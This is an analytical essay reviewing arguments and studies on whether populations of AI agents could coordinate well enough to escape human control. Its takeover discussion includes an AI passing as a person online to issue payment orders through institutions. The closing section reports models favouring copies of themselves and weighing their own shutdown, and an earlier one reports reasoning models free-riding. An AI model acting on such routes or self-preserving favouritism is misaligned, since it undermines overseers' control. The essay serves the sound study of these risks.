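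The example assumes that people already use the whole library, but nobody can read more than a tiny part of it. A system that had absorbed most of it could combine ideas from specialists who never meet. This gain is probably smaller than the original one, because specialists already work together in firms and universities, but some of it is still available.

Vinding also doubts that there is much room above the best humans, at least in chess. On the Elo scale, which predicts results from differences in rating, a beginner has a rating of about 300, the highest human rating ever is 2,882, and the best possible player is estimated at around 3,600. Computers needed more than four decades to get from beating novices to beating the world champion, so the human range is wide, and this slow progress supports Vinding. But the outcome of games against a perfect player would support his opponents, because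 a gap of 700 points is enough to lose nearly every game. The best human would score fewer than two points in 100 games, with half a point for a draw.

He adds that we could understand future machines far better than chimpanzees understand us, because we have general theories of physics, economics and minds. That is probably true, but a person can understand the principles of chess and still lose to a champion without seeing how it happened.

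A larger problem is that a different step from nothing to something could still lie ahead. In *Surprised by Brains*, Yudkowsky compares the arrival of human intelligence to that of the first thing that could copy itself. An observer at the time could have correctly predicted that life would begin only once and still have failed to foresee language. In Hanson's own account, modest improvements also had enormous effects once they crossed a threshold, which is the pattern that worries Yudkowsky.

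Hanson doesn't expect another such jump because most innovation consists of many small improvements. The best locomotives, for instance, improved fairly smoothly from about 1800 on, and the biggest jumps made up only a small part of the total improvement. This is a good reason to think thresholds are rare, but it can't rule one out, since human culture is itself an exception. The one-time-gain argument is therefore evidence against a sudden rise, but it has little bearing on who would be in control after a slow one. Vinding himself says he isn't arguing for complacency.

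### Minds that redesign themselves

Yudkowsky thinks the next threshold is an AI that can rewrite its own mind. In his 2008 essay *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, he distinguishes a process that designs things from the things it designs. Natural selection produced cats, but cats didn't change how natural selection works. People likewise invented writing and science with the same kind of brain that invented farming. The person who discovered Bayes's theorem, a rule for revising beliefs from evidence, could not rewire his brain to follow it.

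Culture gave human brains more knowledge to work with but didn't change their design. An AI that understood its own design could improve the part of itself that makes improvements, and the improved version could do the same. Yudkowsky can therefore accept that culture explains nearly all the growth in human power since the last ice age, and add that nobody has yet seen what happens when a mind improves its own design in this way.

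Whether this would cause a sudden rise depends on how quickly the AI becomes more capable compared with how quickly the remaining improvements become harder to find. Suppose the first round of redesign takes a year. If each later round takes 20% less time than the one before, ten rounds take about four and a half years, and even an unlimited number would take only five. If each round takes 20% longer, ten rounds take 26 years. Even if the rounds get shorter, the rise won't happen within weeks unless the first round is very short.

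Yudkowsky expects acceleration partly because hominids under roughly constant selection pressure don't seem to have needed exponentially more time for each gain in intelligence. But if much of the increase came from shared knowledge, the hominid record is a poor guide to how hard it is to redesign a mind. Yudkowsky describes the comparison as reasoning by analogy.

Yudkowsky's reply to Hanson is more convincing about whether humans would be left out than about how fast AI would improve. In the comments on *Surprised by Brains*, Hanson asked what would stop new innovations from spreading as human inventions do. Yudkowsky answered that a person can't install a better algorithm for the cortex. Even if AI systems freely traded such improvements with each other, humans would be left out, however slowly the improvements came.

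### A world that already cooperates

Humans never faced organised opposition from other animals, but an early AI system would face it from humans. In an online discussion with Vishrut Arya, a writer called Matt argued that the first AGIs will be "born into a culture already capable of coordinating". Matt concluded that the power gap between AI and humans would, at least at first, be much smaller than the gap between humans and other animals.

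This is a good argument against fearing a lone machine. A chimpanzee that survives an encounter with a hunter can't describe him to chimpanzees in the next forest. A company that catches an AI system breaking into its computers can warn other companies the same day, and governments can send engineers or soldiers to shut it down.

Arya replied that an AGI could use human cooperation too. It could pass for a person online, and since it would need people's help, it would have a reason to learn how they behave. Human institutions make this easier because they rely on roles. A bank clerk who receives a valid payment order will usually carry it out without knowing who wrote it. An AI system could give such an order, which no chimpanzee could do. Institutions that protect people well against an outsider may therefore protect them less well against a system that works inside them.

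Arya also responded to the argument that science, infrastructure and wealth decide conflicts, and that an AI would start without them. Arya thinks these are just what intelligence produces over time. But people have spent thousands of years accumulating them, and an AI would have to build its own or gain control of what people have built. This head start makes a quick takeover by one early system less likely, but it doesn't guarantee that people will keep their lead over a large population of later systems.

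### Better coordination with weaker members

If coordination brings power, AI systems may gain it by coordinating better than humans do. If a national health service used copies of one artificial doctor for a million ten-minute consultations a day, the copies would together gain about as much experience each day as a full-time human doctor gains in a century. If they could pool that experience, they would share it more completely than any human profession could. The worry would then be about a well-organised population of ordinary machines rather than one brilliant machine.

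This is somewhat reassuring, because members of a well-coordinated population could each be less capable and still have the same total impact. Suppose a population's power is the number of its members, times the ability of each, times the share that remains after process loss. A thousand people with an ability of 1 who lose half their combined ability to poor coordination have a power of 500. A thousand AI systems that lose nothing need an ability of only 0.5 each to match them. Each system would then be less capable than a person, so human inspectors would have a better chance of understanding what it is doing.

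But this assumes a fixed total, and developers have no reason to stop when the total reaches 500. If they go on until each system has an ability of 1, the population will have a power of 1,000, twice that of the people. Better coordination could also make AI systems powerful as a group sooner, while each still looks unimpressive in tests, so anyone who tested them only one at a time would underestimate the danger. However, people may be able to weaken a population that depends on coordination by cutting its members off from each other, which they couldn't do to a single brilliant machine.

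### Intelligence as a property of societies

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, reject the idea of a single machine that improves itself until it far surpasses everyone. They think earlier leaps in intelligence came from new forms of social organisation, made possible by language, writing, law and bureaucracy. Their example is a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding their role in the wider economy. They say the accounting system was more intelligent than he was. They expect the next leap to come from eight billion people interacting with hundreds of billions, and eventually trillions, of AI agents, in a process that resembles the growth of a city.

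*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) compares large models to libraries, markets and bureaucracies. A language model summarises what many people have written, much as a price summarises what many buyers and sellers know. Someone who asks a chatbot for a job application letter is drawing on the letters of thousands of earlier applicants. On this view, a language model is like a library catalogue in that it makes little sense to ask when it will surpass us.

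The comparison explains where a model's knowledge comes from, but not what people can build with the model. Farrell and colleagues argued that large models aren't intelligent agents and that making them bigger won't change this, although they allowed that other systems might become agents some day. A year later, one of them, James Evans, co-wrote a paper describing agents that copy themselves, give the copies separate tasks and recombine the results, which a library catalogue can't do. Even if the underlying model is only a cultural technology, systems built on it can act, and the argument about human control concerns those systems.

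### Debate inside a single model

Evans and colleagues base part of their case on *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026), which Evans and Agüera y Arcas also co-wrote. The study examined individual reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer. The researchers gave 8,262 problems to two such models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to ordinary chat models built on the same base models. They used another AI model to detect signs of conversation in the working. After they allowed for length, R1's working was about 35 percentage points more likely than that of the matching chat model to contain questions and answers to them, and 21 points more likely to contain shifts in perspective.

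To test whether conversation improves the answers, Kim and colleagues altered a smaller model derived from R1. They identified a pattern of internal activity that occurs with words like "Oh!", which express surprise in conversation. They strengthened this pattern while the model solved number puzzles, such as using arithmetic to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4. Accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8%, and fell to 23.8% when they pushed the pattern in the opposite direction.

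The researchers hand-picked the pattern that doubled accuracy. When they instead strengthened conversational patterns chosen at random, accuracy improved by only about 4 percentage points more than with random patterns unrelated to conversation, which is a fairer estimate of what conversation in general contributes. Surprise may also help for a less social reason, since the altered model checked its results against the target nearly six more times per puzzle, something a person working alone can also do. In the researchers' statistical analysis, checking and similar habits explained less than a quarter of the gain, but the rest could have come from anything they didn't measure.

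Kim and colleagues also trained small models to solve the puzzles, rewarding only correct answers and the right format. One model's accuracy rose from near zero to about 58%, and its working came to include more questions and more conflict between perspectives, but hardly any more reconciliation between them. After 40 steps of training, models that had first practised on written dialogues solved 38% of the puzzles, compared with 28% for models that had practised on monologues. But a model with neither kind of practice eventually caught up with the dialogue group, so the dialogues may mainly have sped up learning.

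The study makes it plausible that models reason better when their working raises objections and alternatives. Evans and colleagues go further and say the conversational structure "causally accounts for" the advantage of reasoning models. Kim and colleagues say only that it might play a causal role, and they don't take sides on whether the working is a discussion among simulated people or one mind's simulation of such a discussion.

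Even if the stronger claim is true, it is poor evidence that future intelligence will be spread over many minds. A model that can debate with itself gets some of the benefits of a group without partners, who might take a share of the reward or refuse to help. Its voices may share blind spots, so outside critics would still be useful. But the study makes a single powerful system easier to imagine, which is the opposite of what Evans and colleagues want to show.

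### Whether people keep control

Humans could belong to a society without controlling it. In a society of eight billion people and a trillion AI agents, people would make up less than 1% of the members. Cattle are part of the human economy but have no say in it. The history that Evans and colleagues cite isn't reassuring either, since farmers displaced or absorbed the foragers who came before them.

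Evans and colleagues propose institutions in which people and AI systems keep each other in check. For example, a labour department's AI could look for discrimination in a company's hiring software, and a court's AI could review a risk assessment by the executive branch. The proposal is sensible, but it depends on people building these institutions and keeping enough power to enforce their decisions, so it isn't evidence that humans will remain in charge.

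Gradual change would give people time to notice the trend and change the rules. Suppose AI systems control 1% of the world's resources and people control 99%, and the ratio of the AI share to the human share grows by 30% a year. The AI systems would control half after between 17 and 18 years, without a sudden jump. A rise within weeks would leave people almost no time to respond.

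## How AI agents reach agreement in large groups

People who have hopes or fears about AI populations assume that large numbers of AI agents could agree on a course of action. Researchers have begun to test a small part of this assumption by studying whether language models agree with each other without being asked to.

### Choosing between two letters

In *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2025) studied groups of agents that all ran on the same language model. At the start, half the agents supported the letter "k" and half supported "z". At each step, one randomly chosen agent saw which letter every other agent supported, listed under random names. In the prompt, the researchers described the other agents as its friends and asked which letter it wanted to support. They didn't ask for agreement or offer a reward. The agents had no memory of earlier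 steps and couldn't see their own current letter.

The researchers used letters because models tend to prefer "yes" to "no" regardless of what others choose. They also swapped the two letters at random to cancel any remaining preference.

In groups of 50, each agent chose about ten times. Agents running on Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo became unanimous in all 20 runs, while those running on Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo never did.

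### The majority force

Let *m* be the average opinion, which is the number of agents supporting k minus the number supporting z, divided by the size of the group. It is 0 when the group is evenly split, 1 when everyone supports k and −1 when everyone supports z. For nine of the ten models, the probability that an agent chose k was close to

*P*(*m*) = ½[tanh(*bm*) + 1].

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. The number *b*, which De Marzo and colleagues call the "majority force", measures how strongly a model follows the majority. If *b* is 0, the model is equally likely to choose either option.

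Suppose 60% of a group supports k, so that *m* is 0.2. If *b* is 0.5, the next agent chooses k only 55% of the time, so the majority tends to shrink. If *b* is 2, the next agent chooses k 69% of the time, so the majority tends to grow. The threshold is at *b* = 1, where the next agent chooses k just under 60% of the time. Groups stay close to an even split below this threshold and move towards one side above it.

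Full agreement requires a stronger majority force. Even when nearly everyone supports k, an agent still chooses z with a probability of about e^(−2*b*), so a group of *N* agents has about *N* × e^(−2*b*) dissenters. This number falls to one when the majority force *b* is (ln *N*)/2, which is about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. At that level, the group will soon reach a moment when nobody dissents. But if 1,000 agents had a *b* of only 2, about 20 would be dissenting at any time, and they would almost never all support k at once.

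For most models, *b* fell as the group grew, while the value of *b* needed for full agreement rose. Groups could reliably agree only up to the size at which these two values met.

| Model | Largest group that could reliably agree |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | about 30 |
| GPT-4o | about 80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | about 1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | over 1,000 (the largest group tested) |

These figures are historical because all ten models date from 2023 and 2024, although *Science Advances* published the study in 2026. ScienceAlert's *1000 AI agents started agreeing without anyone telling them to* reports the same limits for the same models. Models that scored higher on tests of knowledge and reasoning could generally agree in larger groups, but ten models are too few to establish how quickly the limit rises with ability.

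Inability to count does not explain why the weaker models failed. When the researchers asked for the most frequent letter in a nearly balanced sequence of 501 letters, GPT-3.5 Turbo was right 80% of the time, compared with 75% for GPT-4 Turbo. Prompt wording did matter for some models, and two of five versions gave very different results for Llama 3 70B.

The limits also depend on a strict definition of agreement. If any agent still disagreed after ten rounds, the researchers divided the group by letter and continued with each part separately. The formula implies that a GPT-4o group at its limit of 80 typically has about one dissenter. That would be enough agreement for many purposes, but as groups grew larger, most models eventually failed to reach even a clear majority.

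### Comparison with Dunbar's number

De Marzo and colleagues conclude that the strongest models can coordinate in larger groups than people can without rules and institutions. They take the human limit to be Dunbar's number, which they put at about 200. This number is an estimate of how many personal relationships someone can maintain, which the anthropologist Robin Dunbar derived from how group size varies with brain proportions in primates.

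Dunbar's number, the proposed limit on human group size, is very uncertain. *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, a press release from De Marzo's university on AlphaGalileo, puts it at 150 to 200, while ScienceAlert gives 150 to 300 and calls the limit debated. Patrik Lindenfors and colleagues reanalysed the primate data in 2021 and argued that the data don't support any single number.

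Even a precise figure for the agents would measure something different from a person's ability to maintain 150 relationships. The person has to remember who the others are and how they have behaved. The agents knew only a random name and a letter for each of the others, and they could view the complete list at any time.

People with such a list might also agree in large groups. In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch had actors give an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line before the real participant answered. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) reports that participants went along about 37% of the time. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) reports that people who answered in writing, without hearing anyone else, made errors less than 0.7% of the time, and that three actors were enough for the full effect. If people follow a majority even when it contradicts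 what they see, they would probably also follow one when choosing between two meaningless letters.

People might still fail to become unanimous. In a group of 1,000, each person would have to choose the less popular letter no more than about once in 1,000 choices, and some would do so more often out of boredom or mischief. A fair comparison would give 1,000 people the same list and number of turns. De Marzo and colleagues didn't test any people, so their study can't show that AI agents are better than humans at this task.

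### Conventions that spread through pairs

People pick up conventions, such as which side of the road to drive on, from those they meet, without knowing everyone's preferences. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents that met only in pairs. In each meeting, both agents chose one of two words at the same time. Each gained 100 points if the words matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The agents remembered their last five meetings and tried to maximise their own points, and the prompt didn't mention a wider population.

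Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had already shown experimentally in a 2025 paper that this game can lead a whole population to adopt the same word, and that a population can favour one word even when its members start without a preference. To study much larger groups, Flint and colleagues measured how likely each of four models was to choose each word after every possible set of memories, then used these probabilities to simulate the agents. They tested 11 pairs of words with social meanings, such as "her" and "his".

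In groups of 24, interaction sometimes strengthened the agents' initial preference and sometimes created or reversed one. The four models started with nearly identical preferences between "her" and "his", but populations of two models settled on "her" and populations of the other two on "his". Agents running on Llama 3.1 initially preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

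The outcome became more predictable as groups grew. GPT-4o agents had no initial preference between "White" and "African", but they settled on "African" in 60% of runs with three agents, 72% with ten, 98% with 100 and nearly all with 1,000. A few early choices can decide the result by chance in a small group, but chance largely averages out as the group grows, so the way the model typically responds to its memories determines which word wins.

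GPT-4o reached agreement among 1,000 agents in this game, although its limit was about 80 when every agent saw the whole list. The results aren't directly comparable, because the agents in pairs had memories and earned points for matching. Flint and colleagues also counted a population as agreeing once 98% of its recent meetings ended in a match. But the contrast suggests that the limit of 80 depends on the experimental design and isn't a fixed property of the model.

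Flint and colleagues use "collective misalignment" to mean a difference between what agents prefer individually and what the group adopts. A group can be misaligned in this sense without acting against human values. But anyone who tested one agent, or even ten, could fail to predict what a thousand would do.

### When the majority is wrong

Models usually do have preferences about questions of substance. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, therefore added a bias, *h*, to the earlier formula:

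*P*(*m*) = ½{tanh[*b*(*m* + *h*)] + 1}.

In an evenly split group, an agent with a bias of 0.2 behaves like an unbiased agent facing a 60% majority. The researchers fitted this formula to nine models, including GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and two versions of Qwen3, on 100 pairs of opinions.

If *b* is above 1 and the bias is small enough, a group can remain stuck on the side its members wouldn't choose from an even start. This can happen with a bias of up to about 0.27 when *b* is 2, and up to about 0.49 when *b* is 3.5. Models that follow the majority more strongly can therefore keep each other on the side they don't prefer even when their bias against it is stronger.

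In some simulations with Gemma 3 27B, groups that started evenly split always moved to the same side. If 90% of the agents started on the other side, though, the group almost always stayed there. When the choice was between renewable energy and fossil fuels, the groups always ended up supporting renewables. The formula predicted that groups could get stuck on about 30% of the opinion pairs for GPT-5 mini and about 60% for Gemini. A stubborn minority could also push some groups to the other side, and those groups stayed there after the minority left.

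"Misalignment" is a strong word for some of these results, since the opinions included preferences between cats and dogs. The agents also could not argue with each other, and the researchers turned reasoning off or kept it to a minimum in the models that offered it. Reasoning might help agents resist the majority or find reasons to join it.

Evidence is mixed on whether AI agents conform to answers that are clearly wrong. Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia (2026), in *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents*, adapted Asch's experiment for models that can read images. Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, reports that the models were always right on their own but began to give wrong answers after learning that others had. The models conformed more when the others were described as scientists or judges than when they were described as children.

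Bose found almost no conformity in three openly available models unless the prompt described the task as a replication of Asch's experiment. With that prompt, gpt-oss-120B went along with the wrong answer 83% of the time, sometimes after stating the right one. Some apparent conformity may therefore come from models acting out a famous experiment. The models also read the line lengths as text, which leaves less room for doubt than an image.

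Newer models also seem to conform more when they are unsure. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, tested six models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, on sentences with a missing word. Each model chose between candidate words 100 times alone and 100 times after reading that other participants had all chosen the word it favoured less. With ten such participants, models chose that word more often by an average of 49 percentage points if they sometimes came up with it themselves. The increase was 30 points for a word they hadn't come up with that was close in meaning to their favourite, and zero for one with a very different meaning. Increasing the number of participants from five to ten made little difference.

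An unsure agent can reasonably treat other agents' answers as evidence. But a large majority is much weaker evidence if those agents have copied each other.

### From following a majority to sharing a goal

The formula for the majority force also describes how atoms line up in a magnet, and atoms have no goals. Agents can therefore reach complete agreement without a joint goal. De Marzo told Dolan that majority-following is "a basic ingredient of coordination, not coordination itself".

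The agents didn't have norms either, because none of them expected the others to comply or could punish those who didn't. They also had no reason to go against the group. Agents in the pairs game did best by choosing the word they thought their partner would choose, and none of the experiments included a free-rider problem.

Human conformity seems to depend on who makes up the majority as well as how large it is. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) describes a 1990 version of Asch's experiment in which people publicly went along with the majority 58% of the time when it came from their own group, but only 8% when it came from another.

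Researchers could test for a joint goal by adapting the experiments in which an adult stopped helping a toddler or chimpanzee partway through a task. The AI agent whose partner stopped would have a tool that could do the partner's work equally well, so it wouldn't need the partner back to finish the task. The instructions must not mention working together, or the agent may just be following them.

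An experiment on norms would need agents that remember and recognise each other, a rule that each could gain by breaking, and a way for agents to punish offenders at some loss to themselves. It would be most informative when most of the group has begun to break the rule. An agent that only follows the majority would then break it too, while one that holds to a norm should object or punish. The game should also be unfamiliar, so that the models can't just reproduce human experiments described in their training data.

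## How AI agents share work and scarce resources

For AI populations to gain an advantage from cooperation as people did, agents must do more than settle on the same letter. A group must get more done than one agent could with the same computing power, and its members must cooperate even when they could gain by not doing so. Researchers have tested both conditions, mostly in small groups.

### Two agents and one program

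*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of coding agents on 652 tasks based on 12 open-source software projects. Each agent had to add a different feature to the same program. The researchers showed that the features were compatible by writing versions that contained all of them, but in 77% of tasks their own solutions changed overlapping code. Each agent saw only its own assignment and worked on a separate copy of the program, though the two could message each other at any time. Software then merged their changes, and the pair succeeded only if both features worked.

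Pairs running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25% of the tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent that added both features. The pairs did worse even though each member could take up to 100 actions of its own.

In a smaller test with 46 tasks, success fell from 69% with two agents to 47% with three and 30% with four. If each extra agent added another feature, success would have fallen even if coordination had not worsened. Two features that each work 83% of the time will both work 69% of the time, and four will all work 47% of the time. Worse coordination would then explain only the difference between this expected 47% and the 30% observed with four agents.

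Later work has revised the benchmark, but the penalty for working in pairs remains. *Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) excluded 183 of the 652 tasks as broken. If those tasks were impossible, the pairs' success rate on the remaining tasks was about 35%, but the single agent's rate would rise in the same proportion. On a subset of 47 tasks, a single agent running on the newer Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 26 times and an ordinary pair 13 times. Anthropic has since released stronger models, so the penalty may be smaller today.

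### Why the pairs failed

The agents spent up to 20% of their steps on messages. The messages reduced conflicting edits but didn't significantly increase success. Pairs that began with a plan had conflicts in 29% of cases, compared with 52% for other pairs. But agents mostly used messages to agree on who would edit which lines, and often didn't discuss what the code should do. One pair divided up the lines without a conflict but still failed because the agents never discussed which values their code should use.

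Khatua and colleagues read the records of 50 failures and assigned each a main cause:

- In 42%, an agent ignored what its partner had clearly told it. One agent heard exactly what its partner was going to add, then carried on as if that code wouldn't exist.
- In 32%, an agent broke a promise. One promised to add a check at particular lines and later reported that it had done so, but the check was missing.
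- In 26%, the agents failed to exchange the information they needed. One asked which approach its partner preferred and got no answer.

Fifty cases are too few for precise percentages, but all three causes are failures of cooperation rather than of programming. It is less clear that people would do better. Khatua and colleagues contrast the agents with human teams but report no results for human pairs on these tasks, and groups of people, too, often do worse than their best member.

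### Counting the computation

Some developers have had much better results with teams. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a tool in which a lead agent sends out other agents to search for information in parallel. According to a summary by the software company ZenML, a team of Claude models outperformed a single Claude Opus 4 by 90.2% in Anthropic's internal tests. But the tool used about 15 times as many tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) as an ordinary chat. Token use accounted for 80% of the variation in performance, so a single agent given as many tokens might have closed much of the gap.

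Comparisons between a team of agents and a single agent often give the team more computation. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, audited nine studies for this problem. Many researchers compare a team with one attempt by one model, but it is fairer to let the model answer the same question several times independently and take the most common answer. Teams had beaten a single attempt in 123 of the comparisons that could be checked this way, but in 53 of these they did no better than repeated attempts. Teams were on average 4.2 percentage points less accurate than a single model given repeated attempts or an equal budget.

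Debate among agents can look useful even when it lowers accuracy. In one of the audited studies, five agents that debated were right 71.5% of the time, compared with 67.0% for a single attempt. But a simple vote on the five agents' answers from before the debate was right 74.7% of the time. The gain over a single attempt came from having five attempts, and debating reduced that gain.

Debate also uses more computation than the number of agents suggests, because each agent has to read what the others wrote. Suppose *K* agents debate for *T* rounds, and the answer makes up a share *r* of the tokens in a single attempt. If each agent reads only the previous round's answers, the debate uses as many tokens as

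*KT* + (*T* − 1)*K*(*K* − 1)*r*

independent attempts. With five agents, two rounds, and answers as long as the question, this comes to 10 + 10 = 20 attempts. A fair test of the debate would therefore compare it with a vote among 20 answers.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) gave single agents and teams the same number of tokens for thinking. The single agent matched or beat five kinds of team on questions that require combining several facts, unless the researchers made the text it was given hard enough to use. For agents that serve users, *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) puts the burden of proof on the multi-agent design. That seems reasonable for a developer with a fixed budget, but it matters less to someone asking how powerful AI populations could become, because a team that uses 15 times the computation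 may still do something that no available single agent can.

### Work that splits well

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, using nine models from three companies. Some teams had a lead agent, some discussed the work as equals, some did both, and some worked separately and pooled their results. The table shows how much better or worse the teams did than a single agent.

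| Task | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | +9% | −35% |
| Office work | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −39% | −70% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents because one can read regulatory filings while another searches the news, and neither has to wait. But in Minecraft, each step depends on the one before. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A team assigned the recipe to one agent, an inventory check to another and the only necessary work to a third. The inventory check was redundant because every agent could already see the inventory.

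Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tended to reduce performance on tasks that a single agent already completed more than 45% of the time. The exact threshold deserves little weight, because there were only six sets of tasks and the set that was easiest to divide among agents was also one on which single agents did badly. The researchers matched the maximum number of steps but not the number of tokens, so some of the gain in financial analysis may also come from extra computation. As models improve, single agents will presumably pass 45% on more of today's tasks, and teams would then be most useful on harder ones.

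A simple model explains why discussion might help weak agents and harm strong ones. Suppose that in each round, a wrong agent becomes right with probability *a* and a right agent becomes wrong with probability *b*. If a share *p* of the agents are right at the start, that share changes by

(1 − *p*)*a* − *pb*.

The change is negative when *p* is above *a*/(*a* + *b*). If *a* is 0.2 and *b* is 0.1, this threshold is 67%. A group that starts at 50% rises to 55% after one round, while a group that starts at 80% falls to 76%. The model doesn't include pressure to agree with the majority, which would make it harder for a lone agent with the right answer to persuade the rest.

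Discussion can help more when the agents know different things. If each of three agents has a 0 or a 1 and the question is whether the total is odd, no agent or pair can do better than guessing, but all three together can be certain. If everyone has the same evidence, discussion can't add any, though it may help the agents think about what they have. But having different evidence doesn't guarantee that discussion will work. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi divided the clues to four-choice questions among agents running on one openly available model, their debates did worse than random guessing.

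ByteByteGo's *How Anthropic Built a Multi-Agent Research System* lists coding as a task less suited to teams of agents, because its parts depend on each other. Large software projects may be an exception. In ten such projects, Du and colleagues counted how many groups of related requirements the finished program fully met. One agent met 8.2% of them using 3.4 million tokens. A loosely organised team of eight met 16.0% using 45 million, and a more structured team met 14.1% using 4.3 million. The structured team's gain was large for a modest increase in computation, although the margins of error are wide and the single agent might have done better with another million tokens.

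### Whether better models make better partners

In *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models puzzles that a single agent can usually solve. They then split the information in each puzzle between two copies of the same model and measured how much the score fell. The weakest models lost roughly half their score. The loss shrank steadily as models became more capable, but even the best models lost some of their score.

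Physical tasks in simulated environments show a similar pattern. In *CoCoBench* (2026), average success fell from 48.8% with two agents to 43.1% with four, although GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 stayed comparatively stable. Greater capability therefore seems to make working together easier, which supports the view that intelligence produces cooperation. The CooperBench results fit this view less well, because Claude Opus 4.6 still succeeded only half as often in a pair as it did alone.

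Better organisation helped agents work together. Du and colleagues built Relic, a system that lets agents propose rules after something goes wrong, such as requiring another agent to review any change to shared code. Once the group adopts a rule, software applies it to later work. On 47 tasks, a pair using Relic succeeded 28 times, compared with 13 for an ordinary pair and 26 for a single agent. The difference of two between the Relic pair and the single agent could easily be chance, but the improvement over the ordinary pair is too large to dismiss.

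### Seven agents and too few places

In all of these tasks, the agents had compatible goals. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) studied a game in which seven agents compete for a shared resource, such as a charging station, that has too few places for all of them. In each round, every agent either tries to use the resource or holds back. If there is room for everyone who tries, they each gain a point and the others each lose one. If too many try, the system overloads and the scores are reversed.

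Each agent used a small language model to predict demand from the numbers in recent rounds, then either acted on the prediction or did the opposite. Johnson then made the population more sophisticated by using different models and by letting agents adjust their behaviour to their results and form "tribes" with similar agents.

When there were places for fewer than about half the agents, the simplest population overloaded the system least. With more places, the diverse, adaptable populations did best and almost never caused an overload. The agents with tribes typically split into groups of three, three and one. If all three agents in a group try for a place at once, they overload a system with two places but not one with four.

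The word "intelligence" in the title overstates what Johnson varied in this experiment. The simplest agents were coins that Johnson weighted so that average demand equalled the number of places. They succeeded more because of his choice of weights than because they were simple. Seven such coins sharing two places would still overload the system in 32% of rounds.

Johnson also reports that, when the resource had only one place, agents in the tribal population that followed their predictions won 84% of the time, although the system was overloaded in 92% of rounds. An agent can win during an overload only by holding back, so these agents must have got most of their wins by staying away rather than by taking the resource.

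Mori and colleagues ran a better test of capability, putting GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 into the same game. Johnson says the larger models did worse. This is a warning that capability may not help, but newer models have since replaced all three, so the result doesn't establish a limit on what AI agents can do.

### Fisheries and public goods

Agents that share a commons can also destroy it. In a 2024 experiment by Giorgio Piatti and colleagues, five AI agents fished in a lake that held 100 tonnes of fish. The fish left at the end of each month doubled, up to 100 tonnes, so the agents could each take ten tonnes a month indefinitely. But each could gain in the short run by taking more. Most models of the time emptied the lake, and even the best kept such resources going in fewer than 54% of runs. The models did better when the researchers prompted them to consider what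 would happen if everyone did the same.

In 2025, David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had language models play a public goods game in which players could choose to join a group that allowed punishment. Some ordinary chat models kept contributing at high levels, while models trained to reason at length, such as OpenAI's o1, often became free riders. Among the Warwick students, by contrast, those who scored higher on reasoning tests cooperated more. By reasoning, an agent can see why a long relationship is worth keeping, but it can also see that it gets back less from its own contribution than it puts in. Which of these it acts on probably depends on what it has learned to aim for.

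*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) argues that greater capability won't solve this problem and may make it worse. In its hypothetical example, AI booking systems reserve extra restaurant tables to make sure their users get seats, and restaurants respond by overbooking. Although each system does its job, hundreds of people end up without dinner while tables sit empty in fully booked restaurants.

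Trivedi and colleagues blame the way developers train AI systems, against fixed tests that don't respond to what the systems do. They support this claim with argument rather than an experiment, and it applies more to the training method than to intelligence itself. A capable system that expected the restaurants to respond might support a rule against false bookings, just as a household might support a fine for missing the ditch digging. The system would still have to prefer the rule to its chance of gaining an advantage over others.

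### Cooperation between similar agents

A central question in the argument that AI populations could dominate is whether copies of an AI would favour each other. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (Perrault and Wilder, 2026) tested this in a simulated economy. Models earned credits for tasks and paid ten per round for upkeep, and a model whose balance fell below zero would shut down. In one example, a model with nine credits could earn one and survive, or earn nothing and give another model 100. The researchers varied how they described the other model and whether future partners would learn of the choice.

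GPT-5.6 Sol valued another model's credits as much as its own if the researchers described that model as its continuation, as a "fork" of itself or as having similar goals. It valued them less if the other model merely had the same weights. It would usually accept its own shutdown to give 10,000 credits to a "continuation" but almost never to a "fork", although the two descriptions were otherwise identical. GPT-5.6 Sol was also more generous when future partners would know what it had done, so part of its cooperation depended on reputation. GLM 5.3 behaved similarly.

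Claude Fable 5.1 was generous to nearly everyone, except a model that spent its spare credits on video games. Publicity made little difference. When the researchers told it that they would repeat the test many times and measure success by average credits, it began to favour copies of itself, while the other two models became more selfish.

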